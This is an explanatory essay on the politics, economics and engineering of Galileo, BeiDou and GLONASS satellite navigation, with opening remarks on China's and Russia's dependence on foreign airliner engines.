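By December 2026 Chinese airlines were flying more than 40 C919s, while the redesigned MC-21 had yet to enter service. As long as the foreign parts keep arriving, COMAC gains experience with every aircraft it builds, and its customers learn to maintain them. But the design becomes harder to change, since every foreign system replaced later needs new tests. Russia has taken on that work for the whole aircraft at once. If it succeeds, no Western government will be able to stop production by withholding an engine.

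Replacing every imported part makes sense mainly for a country that has lost its foreign suppliers or is almost sure to lose them. Russia chose to do this only when it had to. China is buying Western engines while it develops its own, which looks sensible provided that the United States does not impose a full embargo before those engines are ready.

Russia's experience is a rough guide to how such an embargo would affect China. Russia had a domestic engine before it lost the American one, but its first airliner deliveries are still about five years late. China has more money and a larger manufacturing industry, but its engine is not yet certified.

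### Why Airbus could buy American engines

In the 1970s Airbus took the same risk as COMAC by relying on American engines, and the United States allowed their export. Commercial interests helped, because American suppliers earned money from every A300 and European airlines were important customers of Boeing. But American firms also earn money from the C919, and China is a large market for Boeing, so these interests alone do not protect an aircraft maker from being cut off.

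Politics mattered more. France and West Germany were allies, and Washington was not seeking leverage over them in a dispute over vital minerals. Airbus could also have bought a British engine of suitable size from Rolls-Royce, so a ban would have given Rolls-Royce the business without permanently stopping Airbus. COMAC, by contrast, has no other certified engine for the C919.

In 1972 the Nixon administration refused to let General Electric (GE) share the core of a military engine with the French company Snecma, which wanted to use it in a civil engine. President Nixon relented in 1973 after talks with the French president, Georges Pompidou, on condition that GE build the core in America. The two companies' joint venture, CFM International, now supplies the C919's LEAP-1C engine. GE still makes the core, so the engine needs an American export licence even though it is half French.

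## How European allies built Galileo alongside GPS

The American government resisted Galileo more strongly than it had resisted Airbus, because it feared that the new satellites would interfere with its weapons. The countries behind Galileo were mostly NATO allies, and most had agreements that let their armed forces use GPS. They built Galileo anyway, and the EU has budgeted almost €20 billion for it since 2007.

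### The case for a second system

In the mid-1990s, ESA, the European Commission and Eurocontrol (the air traffic control organisation) began developing EGNOS, which broadcasts corrections to GPS. EGNOS makes a receiver more accurate and warns it of unreliable signals, but it is useless without GPS.

The EU decided in 1998 to pursue its own system, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2004), and the next year the Commission published its case for a civilian-controlled system that would work with GPS without depending on it. Hein, in *Europe Decides to Build Up its Own Global Satellite Navigation System*, recalls that governments arrived in Brussels with "wish lists" of contracts for their own industries. Supporters also promised jobs, industrial spin-offs and better road and rail navigation, sometimes with statistics that Hein says did not hold up when checked. He accepts only two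 arguments, ending the GPS monopoly and gaining a place in an important industry. Hein negotiated for Europe and later worked on Galileo at ESA, so his criticism of its supporters is more credible than his approval of the project.

EU transport ministers approved Galileo in March 2002, and ESA's member states agreed on their shares of the cost in May 2003. The EU also recruited foreign partners, including China and Israel, to share the cost and widen the market.

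### American opposition

Lewis (2004) writes in *Galileo and GPS* that the American government officially favoured cooperation, but parts of it hoped Europe would give up. American officials argued that a modernised GPS would make Galileo unnecessary, but the modernisation was too slow for this to convince anyone. They also found Europe's stated motive hard to believe, since the likelihood of the United States shutting off GPS for Europe was, in Lewis's view, "nil". Many Americans suspected that the real aim was commercial advantage or some control over American military operations. The French president, Jacques Chirac, had warned that Europe would become an "American vassal" without Galileo.

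The Pentagon objected more specifically to Europe's plan to put Galileo signals on the same frequencies as the M-code, a new encrypted GPS signal it was preparing for its forces. In December 2001 Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy defence secretary, wrote to the defence ministers of the 15 EU countries. He warned that the overlap would make it harder to keep GPS working in a conflict while denying similar services to an enemy, and asked them to press their civilian colleagues to keep Galileo off the M-code's frequencies.

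Lewis thinks the letter rested on a misunderstanding, because few European defence ministries have the Pentagon's influence over civilian policy. Press reports suggested that the letter backfired. Three months later the transport ministers approved Galileo.

Formal talks between the United States and Europe began in 2002. The Americans first called Galileo unnecessary, then proposed making it a subordinate part of GPS. By 2003 they had recognised that they could not stop a determined Europe, so they concentrated on Galileo's signals.

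### Why moving the signals settled the dispute

An army jams a signal by transmitting noise on its frequencies. In a war the United States would want to jam the open signals that an enemy could use and keep the M-code for itself. If a Galileo signal shared the M-code's frequencies, noise strong enough to block Galileo would block the M-code too.

Some Americans speculated that Europe had planned the overlap, but Hein gives an innocent explanation in Inside GNSS's *Signal Design, International Diplomacy and the Birth of MBOC*. The suitable part of the radio spectrum was almost full, with free gaps only 4 MHz wide. A wider signal allows more accurate measurements, so Galileo could match GPS's accuracy only by sharing frequencies already in use.

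Two signals can share a centre frequency and still be separable. In binary offset carrier (BOC) modulation, a satellite combines its signal with a rapidly alternating wave, which moves most of the power into two bands, one on each side of the centre frequency. In the notation BOC(*m*, *n*), each band is centred about *m* × 1.023 MHz from that frequency and extends *n* × 1.023 MHz in both directions. The M-code is BOC(10, 5), so its power lies mainly between 5 and 15 MHz from the centre frequency. The table applies this rule to the disputed signals, all centred on 1,575.42 MHz.

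| Signal | Type | Main bands, in MHz either side of the centre |
|---|---|---|
| Open signal agreed in 2004 | BOC(1, 1) | 0 to 2 |
| Open signal Europe had preferred | BOC(1.5, 1.5) | 0 to 3 |
| American M-code | BOC(10, 5) | 5 to 15 |
| Galileo's encrypted government signal, after its move | BOC(15, 2.5) | 13 to 18 |

The negotiators dealt with Galileo's encrypted signal first. Trimble reported for *FlightGlobal* that the EU moved it away from the GPS military signal, the M-code, at talks in The Hague, a change American officials called a "breakthrough". The two signals now overlap only at their edges.

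Agreement on the open signal took longer. In February 2004 Europe still preferred BOC(1.5, 1.5) for its accuracy, according to Times Higher Education (2004), while the Americans objected that it would interfere with the M-code. Jamming this signal would also have required noise closer to the M-code's bands. The United States offered to adopt BOC(1, 1) for its own future civilian signal if Europe did the same, and Europe accepted. American forces could then jam the middle of the band and still use the M-code on either side. Penn State's *Galileo Signals and Services* gives the same reason for separating the signals.

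Hein's account of the talks differs only in describing BOC(15, 2.5) as an open-service signal that Europe then removed. He is probably mistaken, because the treaty assigns the signal to the encrypted service and reports from the time also treat the two disputes separately.

### What Europe gave up

Europe and the United States signed the *Agreement on the Promotion, Provision and Use of Galileo and GPS* (Irish Treaty Series, 2012) in Ireland on 26 June 2004. They promised not to "unduly disrupt or degrade" civilian signals, except in areas of military operations. Europe thus accepted that the United States could jam Galileo's open signals in a war zone.

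Europe also gave up some freedom to redesign its signals. Either side must notify the other of a change, and the other has three months to raise concerns about security or interference. If it does, the two must consult and check the new design against partly classified criteria. During the talks, the EU sought confirmation that America would have no veto over future Galileo signals, according to Times Higher Education's *Progress in Galileo-GPS negotiations* (2004). The treaty contains no explicit veto, but either side can use the procedure to delay the other.

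A third concession concerned trade. American companies feared that Europe would make Galileo compulsory or keep its technical details from them. Both sides agreed to publish the details of their open signals, to treat each other's manufacturers equally and to consult before requiring anyone to use a particular system.

Europe soon recovered the lost accuracy. Hein's team programmed a computer to search for better combinations of signals, and after more than a day it found one that puts ten elevenths of the power into BOC(1, 1) and the rest into the wider BOC(6, 1). By his figures, this cut the typical error in measuring the distance to a satellite from about 10 centimetres to 6. In 2005 he invited the American engineers to Munich for what he calls a "non-meeting", with no minutes and no Commission officials. They had set aside a week, but he says they agreed after the first day. Governments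 announced the joint design in July 2007 in *United States and the European Union Announce Final Design* (2007).

The agreement formally took effect on 12 December 2011 for ten years. Both sides wanted to extend it for five more years, but the EU did not complete its approval until June 2022 and had to backdate it, as the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (EU) 2022/1089* (2022) records. This second term ends in December 2026. The agreement then renews automatically for another five years unless one side has given three months' notice, and neither had announced notice by early December.

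### The failed partnership

Europe would have lost its claim to Galileo's frequencies in 2006 if no satellite had used them by then. Surrey Satellite Technology, a British company, built a test satellite called GIOVE-A mainly to meet this deadline. It reached orbit in December 2005 and began transmitting two weeks later.

The EU planned a public-private partnership for the full system. A group of companies would pay about two thirds of the deployment cost and operate Galileo for about twenty years. They would earn the money back by selling services, such as a more accurate encrypted signal, and would receive some public subsidy.

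Lewis cites a forecast by the accountants PricewaterhouseCoopers that Galileo would bring in about $13 billion between 2008 and 2020. He thought this left a comfortable profit if Galileo cost as much to run as GPS, about $750 million a year. Over 13 years those running costs come to almost $10 billion, leaving a little over $3 billion to pay for satellites and reward investors. A revenue shortfall of a quarter would have eliminated that surplus. Lewis also warned that nobody knew how a precise paid signal would compete with a less precise free one.

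GPS had also become a stronger competitor in 2000, when the United States stopped deliberately making its open signal less accurate. A company selling Galileo's signals could charge only for their improvement over the free GPS signal.

Two groups of companies had competed for the contract, but they merged their bids in 2005, and the EU lost the bargaining power that competition had given it. The eight companies in the merged group argued over the division of work. They also refused to bear the risk that too few customers would pay, or that satellites they had not designed would fail. Ministers abandoned the negotiations in June 2007. The EU's auditors concluded two years later that the partnership had been unrealistic and that the Commission had prepared it badly.

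In November 2007, EU governments agreed to pay for Galileo's deployment entirely with public money, much of it unspent from the farm budget. The companies became contractors again, paid to build satellites whether or not anyone bought a service.

### What it cost

Early estimates, which Hein calls optimistic, put development at €1.1 billion and the complete system at €3.2–3.6 billion. The table compares the original plan with the later budgets. The amounts are in the prices of the time, and the last three budgets also cover EGNOS.

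| Phase | Original plan | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| Development and first satellites, to about 2010 | €1.1 billion, public | About €2.1 billion, public |
| Deployment, 2007–2013 | About €2.1 billion, mostly private | €3.4 billion, public |
| Completion and operation, 2014–2020 | Paid for largely by customers | €7.1 billion, public |
| Operation and second generation, 2021–2027 | Paid for largely by customers | €9.0 billion, public |

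The first two phases overlap, because part of the 2007–2013 budget paid to finish development. The EU's three budgets add up to €19.5 billion, about six times the early estimates, but those estimates covered only building the system, while the budgets also cover two decades of running and replacing it. The overrun on construction was still large. By the end of 2013 the EU had budgeted more for a single phase than the lower estimate for the entire system, and only four satellites of the operational design were in orbit.

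The switch to public money changed who bore the risk more than it changed the total cost. A private operator would have wanted a return on its investment, and Lewis expected it to ask the EU for a larger subsidy if its customers did not pay enough.

### Services, failures and launches

Galileo's first services began in December 2016, eight years later than planned. Under open sky, a good receiver can usually find its position to within a metre or two. The EU had planned to charge for a high-accuracy signal but decided in 2018 to make it free. The resulting correction service, which began in January 2023, is designed to locate suitable receivers to within about 20 centimetres horizontally. ESA, which led Galileo's design, calls it the world's most precise satellite navigation system.

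In July 2019 Galileo's navigation and timing services failed for about a week. The fault was in ground equipment that predicts where each satellite will be and what its clock will read. The satellites kept transmitting, but a receiver cannot work out its own position from out-of-date satellite positions. Few people noticed, because phones went on using GPS and the other systems, but the failure was embarrassing for a project meant to protect Europe from losing GPS.

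By October 2026 Europe had launched 34 of its 38 first-generation satellites, according to ESA (2026), and planned to launch two more by the end of the year. It had also ordered 16 second-generation satellites, four of them that month. The new generation will have better antennas and clocks, and its satellites will be able to communicate with each other. The first should fly in 2028.

The EU is also working to protect receivers from spoofing, in which someone transmits false signals to mislead them. Galileo already lets receivers check that its navigation data are genuine. In September 2026, five satellites spent two hours broadcasting a new encrypted signal that is harder to fake, and engineers in Norway and the Netherlands used it to calculate their positions (ESA, *Galileo's first civil authenticated position fix under spoofing conditions*, 2026).

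Europe has had more trouble launching Galileo satellites. Russian Soyuz rockets carried many of the earlier ones until Russia ended the arrangement in 2022, after its invasion of Ukraine. Europe's new Ariane 6 rocket was late, so in 2024 the American company SpaceX launched four satellites on its Falcon 9 rockets.

Galileo satellites contain secret equipment, so the EU had to agree with the United States on how to protect it during the launches. Their agreement, published by the Council of the European Union, calls continuing cooperation between the two "indispensable". An American refusal would have delayed new satellites without affecting those already in orbit, so this dependence is milder than COMAC's on American engines. An Ariane 6 launched the next two satellites in December 2025, and both were in service by July 2026, according to ESA's *Two new Galileo satellites enter service* (2026).

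### Users who never left GPS

Galileo now serves more than five billion smartphone users, by ESA's count. Hardly any of them chose it, because their phones' receivers automatically use signals from several satellite navigation systems, including Galileo.

The 2004 agreement made receivers that use both systems cheap. Since the open signals of Galileo and modernised GPS share a centre frequency and have similar spectra, one antenna and mostly the same electronics can receive both. A chip maker has to add Galileo's codes and some processing, but not a second radio.

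The negotiators also had to account for a small difference between the two systems' clocks. When a receiver mixes systems, this difference becomes a fifth unknown, so three GPS satellites and one Galileo satellite would no longer be enough. Both sides therefore agreed to broadcast the difference, which leaves four unknowns. They also agreed to match their coordinate systems as closely as possible, because otherwise the same street corner would have two slightly different positions.

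A second satellite system helps users most where buildings hide part of the sky. Studies made during the negotiations estimated that it would improve accuracy there by 25 to 40 per cent, according to Inside GNSS. Each system also adds a little background noise for the other. The negotiators limited the resulting loss of signal quality to 0.1 decibels, or about 2 per cent.

Patents nearly spoiled this arrangement. Two British engineers who had worked on the joint signal filed patents on it, with their defence ministry as owner, and a company began asking receiver makers for royalties. Some manufacturers held back until Britain and the Commission settled the matter.

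The EU has since made Galileo compulsory in some products. Emergency call systems in new car models have had to support it since 2018, and smartphones sold in the EU since 2022. Lewis had predicted that financial pressure might lead Europe to mandate Galileo. These rules are milder than American companies feared, because manufacturers may include GPS as well. They also cost little, since most phone chips already supported Galileo.

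Galileo's signal earns the EU almost nothing because it is free and easy to add to receivers. EUSPA, the EU agency that operates Galileo, estimates that companies worldwide earned about €260 billion from navigation devices and services in 2023. Most of that revenue would exist with GPS alone, and the treaty lets American chip makers sell Galileo receivers on the same terms as their European competitors.

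Europe's independence depends less on Galileo's share of use than on whether equipment still works without GPS. A phone that ordinarily uses both systems does, but most airliners have satellite receivers that work only with GPS. Because the two systems share frequencies, one jammer at 1,575.42 MHz can block the main open signals of both. Receivers that use Galileo's other frequencies are harder to block completely.

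### Is the insurance worth its price?

The current budget is about €1.3 billion a year. The Dutch estimate is that losing GPS for two days would cost European transport €220 million. At that rate, Galileo would have to prevent the losses from about 12 days without GPS every year to pay for itself through transport alone. If the chance of a month-long outage is 1 per cent a year, the expected annual loss to transport, *p* × *L* in the insurance inequality, is only €33 million.

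Other benefits may well make up the difference. The budget is less than €3 a year per EU resident. In return, residents get better positioning in cities and a backup for transport, telephone networks and electricity grids. The backup is valuable even if no American president is hostile, because GPS could also fail by accident, as Galileo did in 2019.

Europe may have begun to benefit from Galileo before it launched anything. Lewis says the United States stopped blurring GPS in 2000 partly because of the threat of Galileo, since the blurring gave other countries a reason to build their own systems. An American colleague told Hein that Galileo was "the best investment in GPS", because GPS improved rapidly after a period of stagnation. No one can say how much of this would have happened anyway. Users everywhere benefited from the improvements, although Europeans paid for the competition.

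### The encrypted service and Britain

Galileo's Public Regulated Service (PRS) is an encrypted signal for government-authorised users such as police, customs and border guards. Encryption makes it hard to fake, and governments can keep it for their own forces when the open signals are jammed. Its designers built it to a near-military standard but did not list armed forces among its users, because the EU presented Galileo as a civilian system. As Hein recalls, the working formula was that the military "may use it".

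The PRS is the part of Galileo that could replace the military GPS signals, which European armed forces receive through NATO and can use only with American permission. Many of those forces at first regarded it as a costly duplicate, but Hein thinks recent wars have made the case for it much stronger. He also says outsiders can track the PRS signal without the access codes, and he questions the expense of the separate national schemes for managing keys.

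Because the EU controlled the encrypted PRS, it could deny others access. After Britain voted to leave the EU, the Commission said in 2018 that British companies could no longer work on the most sensitive parts of the PRS and that Britain would lose its automatic right to use the service. The EU also moved a backup security centre from Britain to Spain. British ministers protested that their country had helped pay for and build the system. The EU's negotiator, Michel Barnier, replied that Britain had voted for the rules that kept non-members out of this work.

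Britain could have sought a special agreement on access to Galileo's encrypted signal, but Theresa May, then prime minister, announced in late 2018 that British forces would not rely on a system whose security Britain could not help to oversee. Her government began planning a British system, estimated to cost £3 billion to £5 billion. Her successor's government dropped the plan in September 2020, after spending about £60 million on studies. British phones still use Galileo's open signal, and British forces use encrypted GPS.

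## How China and Russia built satellite navigation for their armed forces

Britain could do without Galileo's encrypted signal because its forces still had the American one. Chinese and Russian forces can't use the encrypted American signal, and in a war with the United States they could lose the open GPS signal as well. Both countries therefore built satellite navigation for their armed forces first and looked for civilian users afterwards.

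### Positioning with two satellites

China's first system needed far fewer satellites than GPS. In 1983 the engineer Chen Fangyun proposed that two would be enough, according to Beijing Review's *Your Place in the World* (2009). Researchers confirmed the idea by calculation the next year and demonstrated it in 1989.

Both satellites are in geostationary orbit, where they stay above the same point on the equator. A ground station sends a signal through them to the user's terminal, which replies. The station times the round trips to get the terminal's distances from the satellites, d₁ and d₂. These narrow the position to a circle, and a map of ground heights supplies the missing information. With the Earth's centre as the origin, the station solves

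(x − x₁)² + (y − y₁)² + (z − z₁)² = d₁²

(x − x₂)² + (y − y₂)² + (z − z₂)² = d₂²

x² + y² + z² = (R + h)²

Here *R* is the Earth's radius and *h* is the height of the ground at the terminal. There are usually two solutions, one in each hemisphere, and the station discards the southern one. The clock error *b* from the GPS equations does not appear, because the station does all the timing with its own clock.

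The method has weaknesses for an army. If the map is wrong by 100 metres, a position in Beijing shifts by about 90. The user waits 0.7 seconds for an answer because the signals make six trips of some 36,000 kilometres, and an airliner flies about 180 metres in that time. A terminal can give away its location when it transmits, and the station can serve only a limited number of users. But the station has every user's position, so a commander could follow his units much as the manager of a taxi company can see every car, an example given by Beijing Review.

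### Opposition and approval

The project had little support from China's leaders for its first decade. According to *The Research, Development, and Acquisition Process for the Beidou Navigation Satellite Programs* (Pollpeter, Besha and Krolikowski, 2014), they saw no reason to pay for something GPS gave them free. China was poor, and its human spaceflight programme had priority. The rocket scientist Qian Xuesen, the army officer Bu Qingjun and Chen lobbied for the system. The government had to divert money from other programmes before work on a prototype could start.

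Engineers also argued over whether to buy foreign satellites. According to Beijing Review, a new Chinese model could reuse only 20 to 30 per cent of the previous model's technology, compared with 70 per cent for foreign models, which made the Chinese design much riskier.

The Chinese government approved BeiDou in January 1994. Images of American precision weapons in the 1991 Gulf War had strengthened the military case for it, and the *Yinhe* affair and the missile tests of 1996 later added to that case. BeiDou's satellites were based on an earlier type, the first of which leaked fuel in November 1994 and never reached its position. A second succeeded in 1997, and the first two BeiDou satellites followed in late 2000.

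### From China to the world

| Phase | Area served | Satellites | Who calculates the position | Official accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeiDou-1 | China; satellites from 2000, in operation from 2003 | 2, plus spares | The ground station | 20 m |
| BeiDou-2 | Asia-Pacific, from 2012 | 15 | The user's receiver | 10 m |
| BeiDou-3 | The world, from 2020 | 30 | The user's receiver | 10 m, or 0.3 m with a correction signal |

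BeiDou-2 works like GPS, so its receivers don't have to transmit and any number of people can use it. A system of satellites at the height GPS uses needs about 24 for everyone always to have four in view, because each satellite is above the horizon at any one place only about a third of the time. BeiDou-2 needed fewer because China put most of its satellites in orbits that take exactly a day. Some of these are geostationary, and others trace a figure of eight over Asia and spend much of the day high in the sky, where tall buildings are less likely to block their signals.

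BeiDou-2 still depended partly on foreign clocks. The first satellite, which reportedly carried only Chinese clocks, had timing problems. Later satellites combined Chinese clocks with backups from SpectraTime, a Swiss company that also supplied Galileo. Pollpeter and colleagues found no evidence that Chinese firms had copied the Swiss clocks, but did not rule it out. BeiDou-3 uses Chinese clocks.

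BeiDou-3 covers the world mainly with satellites in lower orbits, which spend most of their time out of sight of China. Radio links between the satellites let Chinese controllers reach the ones on the far side of the Earth. The last satellite went up on 23 June 2020, according to *BeiDou* (Millner, Maksim and Huhmann, 2022).

Building in steps gave China, which could not yet afford 24 satellites, some service 17 years before the global system was ready. It also let the government see each system work before deciding on the next. But early users had to replace their terminals, and the programme was slow. Pollpeter and colleagues count 34 years from 1986 to 2020, against 22 for GPS, and conclude that China gained little or no speed by starting later. That comparison is a bit harsh, since for much of that time China was not trying to cover the world.

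### China's partnership with Galileo

In September 2003, three years after the first BeiDou launches, the European Commission announced that China would join Galileo. China was to contribute at least €230 million, according to *E.U.-China Partnership on the Galileo Satellite System* (Matias, 2007). The Europeans wanted China's money and access to its huge market for receivers. China hoped to learn from European engineers and liked the prospect of weakening the American lead.

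American officials feared that Galileo's technology would reach the Chinese armed forces, which had been under an EU arms embargo since 1989, and that China might use Galileo in a war over Taiwan. The EU replied that it would reserve the encrypted signal, the PRS, for European police, emergency services and peacekeepers. This didn't satisfy Washington, and it made Galileo much less useful to China. Chinese forces could have used only the open signal, and Europe had agreed in 2004 that the United States could jam that signal in a war zone. With Galileo as well as GPS, China would still have depended on Western suppliers.

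China also lost its say in Galileo's development when the joint body managing it, on which China had a seat, closed at the end of 2006. The EU agency that took over did not admit outside members.

In November 2006 the Chinese news agency Xinhua announced that BeiDou would offer an open service accurate to 10 metres. China, the EU's partner in Galileo, was now planning a free competitor to it. Matias says analysts had expected the enlarged BeiDou to serve only the military, which would have explained why China was also paying for Galileo.

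China planned to build its own system before it became a partner in Galileo. In a 2000 paper, the Chinese government made an independent system a priority, and China applied for frequencies for a larger BeiDou the same year. Its later exclusion from the sensitive parts of Galileo may have made China more determined, or helped the people who wanted a civilian service.

### The contest over frequencies

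The International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, keeps the register of satellite frequencies. A country that files a claim has seven years to start using the frequencies, and countries that file later must coordinate with it. According to the usual Chinese account, the deadline for BeiDou-2 was 17 April 2007. China launched a satellite on 14 April, and engineers picked up its signal on the evening of the deadline. Europe had met its own deadline with the test satellite GIOVE-A, so China and Europe now had valid claims to overlapping frequencies.

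BeiDou-2's planned signals overlapped heavily with Galileo's Public Regulated Service (PRS). The PRS has its main power 13 to 18 MHz either side of 1,575.42 MHz. BeiDou-2's signals were to be centred on 1,561.098 and 1,589.742 MHz and to extend about 2 MHz either side.

| Band | Galileo's PRS, in MHz | BeiDou-2, in MHz | Overlap, in MHz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | 1,557.5–1,562.6 | 1,559.1–1,563.1 | 3.6 |
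| Upper | 1,588.2–1,593.3 | 1,587.7–1,591.8 | 3.6 |

Nearly nine tenths of each BeiDou band overlapped with the PRS, Galileo's encrypted signal. Receivers could still tell the BeiDou and PRS signals apart by their codes, but European forces could not jam BeiDou on these frequencies without also jamming the PRS. The Pentagon had faced the same problem with Galileo and the M-code a few years earlier.

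That dispute had ended when Europe, an ally with much to gain from cooperation, moved its signals. China had no comparable reason to move and, if anything, benefited from a signal that NATO countries would hesitate to jam. The two sides completed their coordination through the ITU in 2015, and BeiDou still broadcasts on 1,561.098 MHz.

BeiDou-3 added an open signal on 1,575.42 MHz, the frequency that GPS and Galileo use, which makes it easy to build one receiver for all three. Jamestown Foundation's *BeiDou and Strategic Advancements in PRC Space Navigation* argues that an interoperability agreement between China and the United States reduced the strategic value of GPS by making it easier to switch to BeiDou. This is clearly true for phone owners, but armed forces still have to replace encrypted receivers.

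### Text messages and ground transmitters

BeiDou-1 terminals already exchanged signals with a ground station, so adding text messages was a small step. Messages could be up to 120 characters long, and some users cared more about them than about navigation. During the rescue work after the 2008 Sichuan earthquake, the press praised BeiDou for its messages. More than 50,000 Chinese fishing boats have terminals that can send an alarm from far out at sea. Sewall and colleagues note that boats in disputed waters could use the same function to call in China's maritime militia.

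Sewall and colleagues write that a BeiDou message can hold 78 bytes or 1,200 Chinese characters. These limits can't both apply to one service, since 78 bytes hold about 39 Chinese characters. They probably confused BeiDou's short global messages with the longer ones it offers in and around China. Under either limit, the system carries too little data to track large numbers of people, though China is considering low-orbit satellites that could carry more.

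Huawei put the messaging function into an ordinary phone in 2022. According to People's Daily's *BeiDou Navigation Satellite System drives economic growth and social development* (2026), more than 70 phone models had it by October 2026, and the cost of the messaging chips had fallen by 70 per cent. The newspaper also claims 450 million activated users, which is hard to reconcile with its figure of 50 million chips of the new design. Chinese speakers count large numbers in units of ten thousand, so a translator may have turned 4.5 million (450 ten-thousands) into 450 million.

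China has also kept Loran-C, an older ground-based navigation system, mainly along its east coast. Its stations transmit synchronised low-frequency pulses. A receiver measures the difference in arrival time between pulses from two stations, which places it somewhere on a curve called a hyperbola. A second pair of stations gives another hyperbola, which crosses the first at the receiver's position. Loran is less accurate than a satellite system, but its signals are much harder to jam because they are far stronger when they arrive.

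The United States switched off its Loran stations in 2010, but China plans to expand its Loran network and combine it with BeiDou, low-orbit satellites and sensors that track movement without an outside signal. Such backups matter most to armed forces, which are more likely to face jamming than a foreign government turning off the signal.

### How BeiDou got its users

As late as 2010, GPS had 95 per cent of the Chinese market for navigation receivers. BeiDou-1 could serve 800,000 users but had 120,000 in 2012. Even the army was not fully committed to it. Border patrols used BeiDou to navigate and communicate, but apparently still turned to GPS when they needed a precise position.

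Price was a large part of the problem. The first Chinese navigation chip, which appeared in 2008, took almost three years and tens of millions of yuan to develop. A few years later, even the cheapest Chinese receiver, a very basic one, cost several times as much as a comparable GPS unit.

The Chinese government created demand for BeiDou by requiring it in some vehicles. From 2013 the transport ministry made it compulsory in new long-distance coaches, tour buses and lorries carrying dangerous goods in nine provinces, and in 2020 officials reportedly urged carmakers to include it within two years. State purchasing rules favoured domestic firms, which also received subsidies and cheap loans. COMAC gets similar guaranteed orders from Chinese airlines. But a lorry with a BeiDou receiver could also use GPS, so its owner suffered less from a weak product than an airline would.

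Phone makers needed less pressure to adopt BeiDou, because adding another system improved their products at little cost. In 2013 the American chip maker Qualcomm and South Korea's Samsung became the first to use it in phones. By 2019 it was in more than 70 per cent of Chinese phones, according to the Taipei Times. *Expansión del sistema de navegación BeiDou* (2026) reports that it was in over 98 per cent of the 124 million smartphones made and sold in China in the first half of 2026. About 10 million cars and 26 million electric bicycles with BeiDou also went on sale in those six months.

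Chinese officials once hoped BeiDou would take 70 to 80 per cent of the home market by 2020. Its nominal share is now higher than that, but phones that support BeiDou also support GPS, and Sewall and colleagues could not establish whether Chinese receivers can give BeiDou priority. Counts of use are even less reliable. The industry association behind the 2026 figures reports more than 100 million service requests a day, while People's Daily quotes the map company Amap as counting a trillion positioning requests in one day, so the association and Amap must be counting different things.

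In July 2026 China finished upgrading its BeiDou satellites in orbit. Xinhua's *China's BeiDou Navigation Satellite System completes in-orbit upgrade* (2026) reports 50 working satellites and an accuracy of better than 10 metres worldwide. A correction signal improves this to 0.3 metres horizontally and 0.6 metres vertically. The 10-metre figure is a cautious official limit, and phones are usually more accurate.

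### Sales abroad

China promotes BeiDou abroad mostly as part of other projects. In 2013 it agreed with Thailand, BeiDou's first foreign partner, on more than $300 million of disaster relief, electricity and transport projects that would use the system. It later sold or subsidised railways and pipelines that rely on BeiDou for positioning and timing.

Many of these projects include reference stations. A reference station is a receiver at a precisely known location. It compares that location with the one it calculates from the satellites and sends the correction to nearby receivers, which can then be accurate to centimetres. American stations abroad are mostly in rich countries. Chinese companies have reportedly built stations in eleven sub-Saharan African countries, and Indonesia, Myanmar, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia are said to have approved them.

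These stations create more dependence than the satellites do. Anyone can receive the satellite signal, and a buyer who falls out with China can use GPS. But the operator of a correction service can usually refuse a particular customer, and a railway or port designed around centimetre accuracy can't easily manage without the service. China is the leader here, and its customers depend on it as it once depended on GPS. It's hard to say how much leverage China has gained, because nobody knows how many of these customers have alternative stations.

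According to People's Daily, BeiDou products have reached more than 140 countries and regions, but that count could include both countries that use them across a national railway and countries that have imported only a box of receivers. Xinhua's *China pushes BeiDou navigation system deeper into global markets* (2026) reports that China opened a base in September to organise demonstration projects abroad. The need for such projects suggests that foreign demand is not yet strong.

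A few governments have sought access to BeiDou's encrypted military signal. China reportedly gave Pakistan access in 2018, and Indian sources say that Pakistani forces have stopped using GPS. Chinese military sources claim that Iran also has access. Saudi Arabia's consultative assembly approved a draft agreement on military use in 2019, but little is known about what followed. If these countries rely on BeiDou instead of GPS, China rather than the United States could cut off their service. That is a sensible trade for Iran, but less clearly so for Saudi Arabia.

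### What the output and cost figures count

The output of China's satellite navigation industry grew from $11.8 billion in 2012 to $68.3 billion in 2021, according to figures that Sewall and colleagues cite. The total covers chips, navigation software, terminals and related services. It comes from an association that GPS World's *New BeiDou white paper touts system's successes* calls semi-official. Because the total covers satellite navigation in general, it includes products that would have sold just as well with GPS alone, and is a poor measure of what BeiDou itself has added to the economy.

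Growth has also fallen short of expectations. A 2021 forecast put output at $156 billion by 2025. People's Daily says the industry grew by more than 53 per cent from 2021 to 2025. If it started from the roughly 400 billion yuan that state media expected for 2020, it reached about 610 billion yuan ($86 billion).

Estimates of BeiDou's cost are similar. Pollpeter and colleagues give about $8 billion for expanding it into a global system and also mention 60 billion yuan by 2020, which was about $10 billion when they wrote. The Taipei Times also gives $10 billion. This agreement is weak evidence that the figures are right, because China has published no full accounts and the estimates may come from the same few statements. It is also unclear whether they include BeiDou-1, the ground stations or the military receivers.

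The decision to build BeiDou doesn't depend on its exact cost. Even $20 billion, twice the usual estimate, comes to less than $800 million a year from 1994 to 2020. China now spends over $200 billion a year on defence, and without BeiDou many of its missiles and ships would rely on GPS, which is controlled by the United States, its most likely enemy.

### GLONASS and the yearly bill

The Soviet Union started GLONASS in 1976 and launched the first satellite in 1982. Russia inherited the system and completed its constellation of 24 satellites at the end of 1995. GLONASS was then as extensive as GPS, but its satellites lasted only about three years.

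A system of *N* satellites that each last *T* years needs *N*/*T* replacements a year. The table shows this rate for several types of satellite, based on their design lives. Satellites often outlast their design lives, so the real rates can be lower.

| System | Satellites | Design life in years | Replacements a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLONASS, 1990s | 24 | 3 | 8 |
| GLONASS-M, from 2003 | 24 | 7 | 3.4 |
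| GLONASS-K, from 2011 | 24 | 10 | 2.4 |
| BeiDou, as planned in 2014 | 35 | 8 | 4.4 |
| GPS, newest type | 31 | 15 | 2.1 |

The Soviet Union had spent two decades building GLONASS, but Russia could not pay for eight satellites a year. Its space budget fell by about 80 per cent in the 1990s, and by 2001, after six years of neglect, only about seven satellites were working. A user had two or three in view on average and needed four to calculate a position.

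In August 2001 the Russian government adopted a ten-year programme to restore GLONASS, and rising oil revenues paid for it. Longer-lasting satellites helped as much as the money, since they more than halved the number of replacements needed. Matias reports that in May 2007 Russia promised full service by 2009. The system did not reach full service until 2011, partly because a rocket carrying three satellites fell into the Pacific in December 2010. Russia lost another three in 2013, when a rocket crashed just after launch because workers had installed its sensors upside down.

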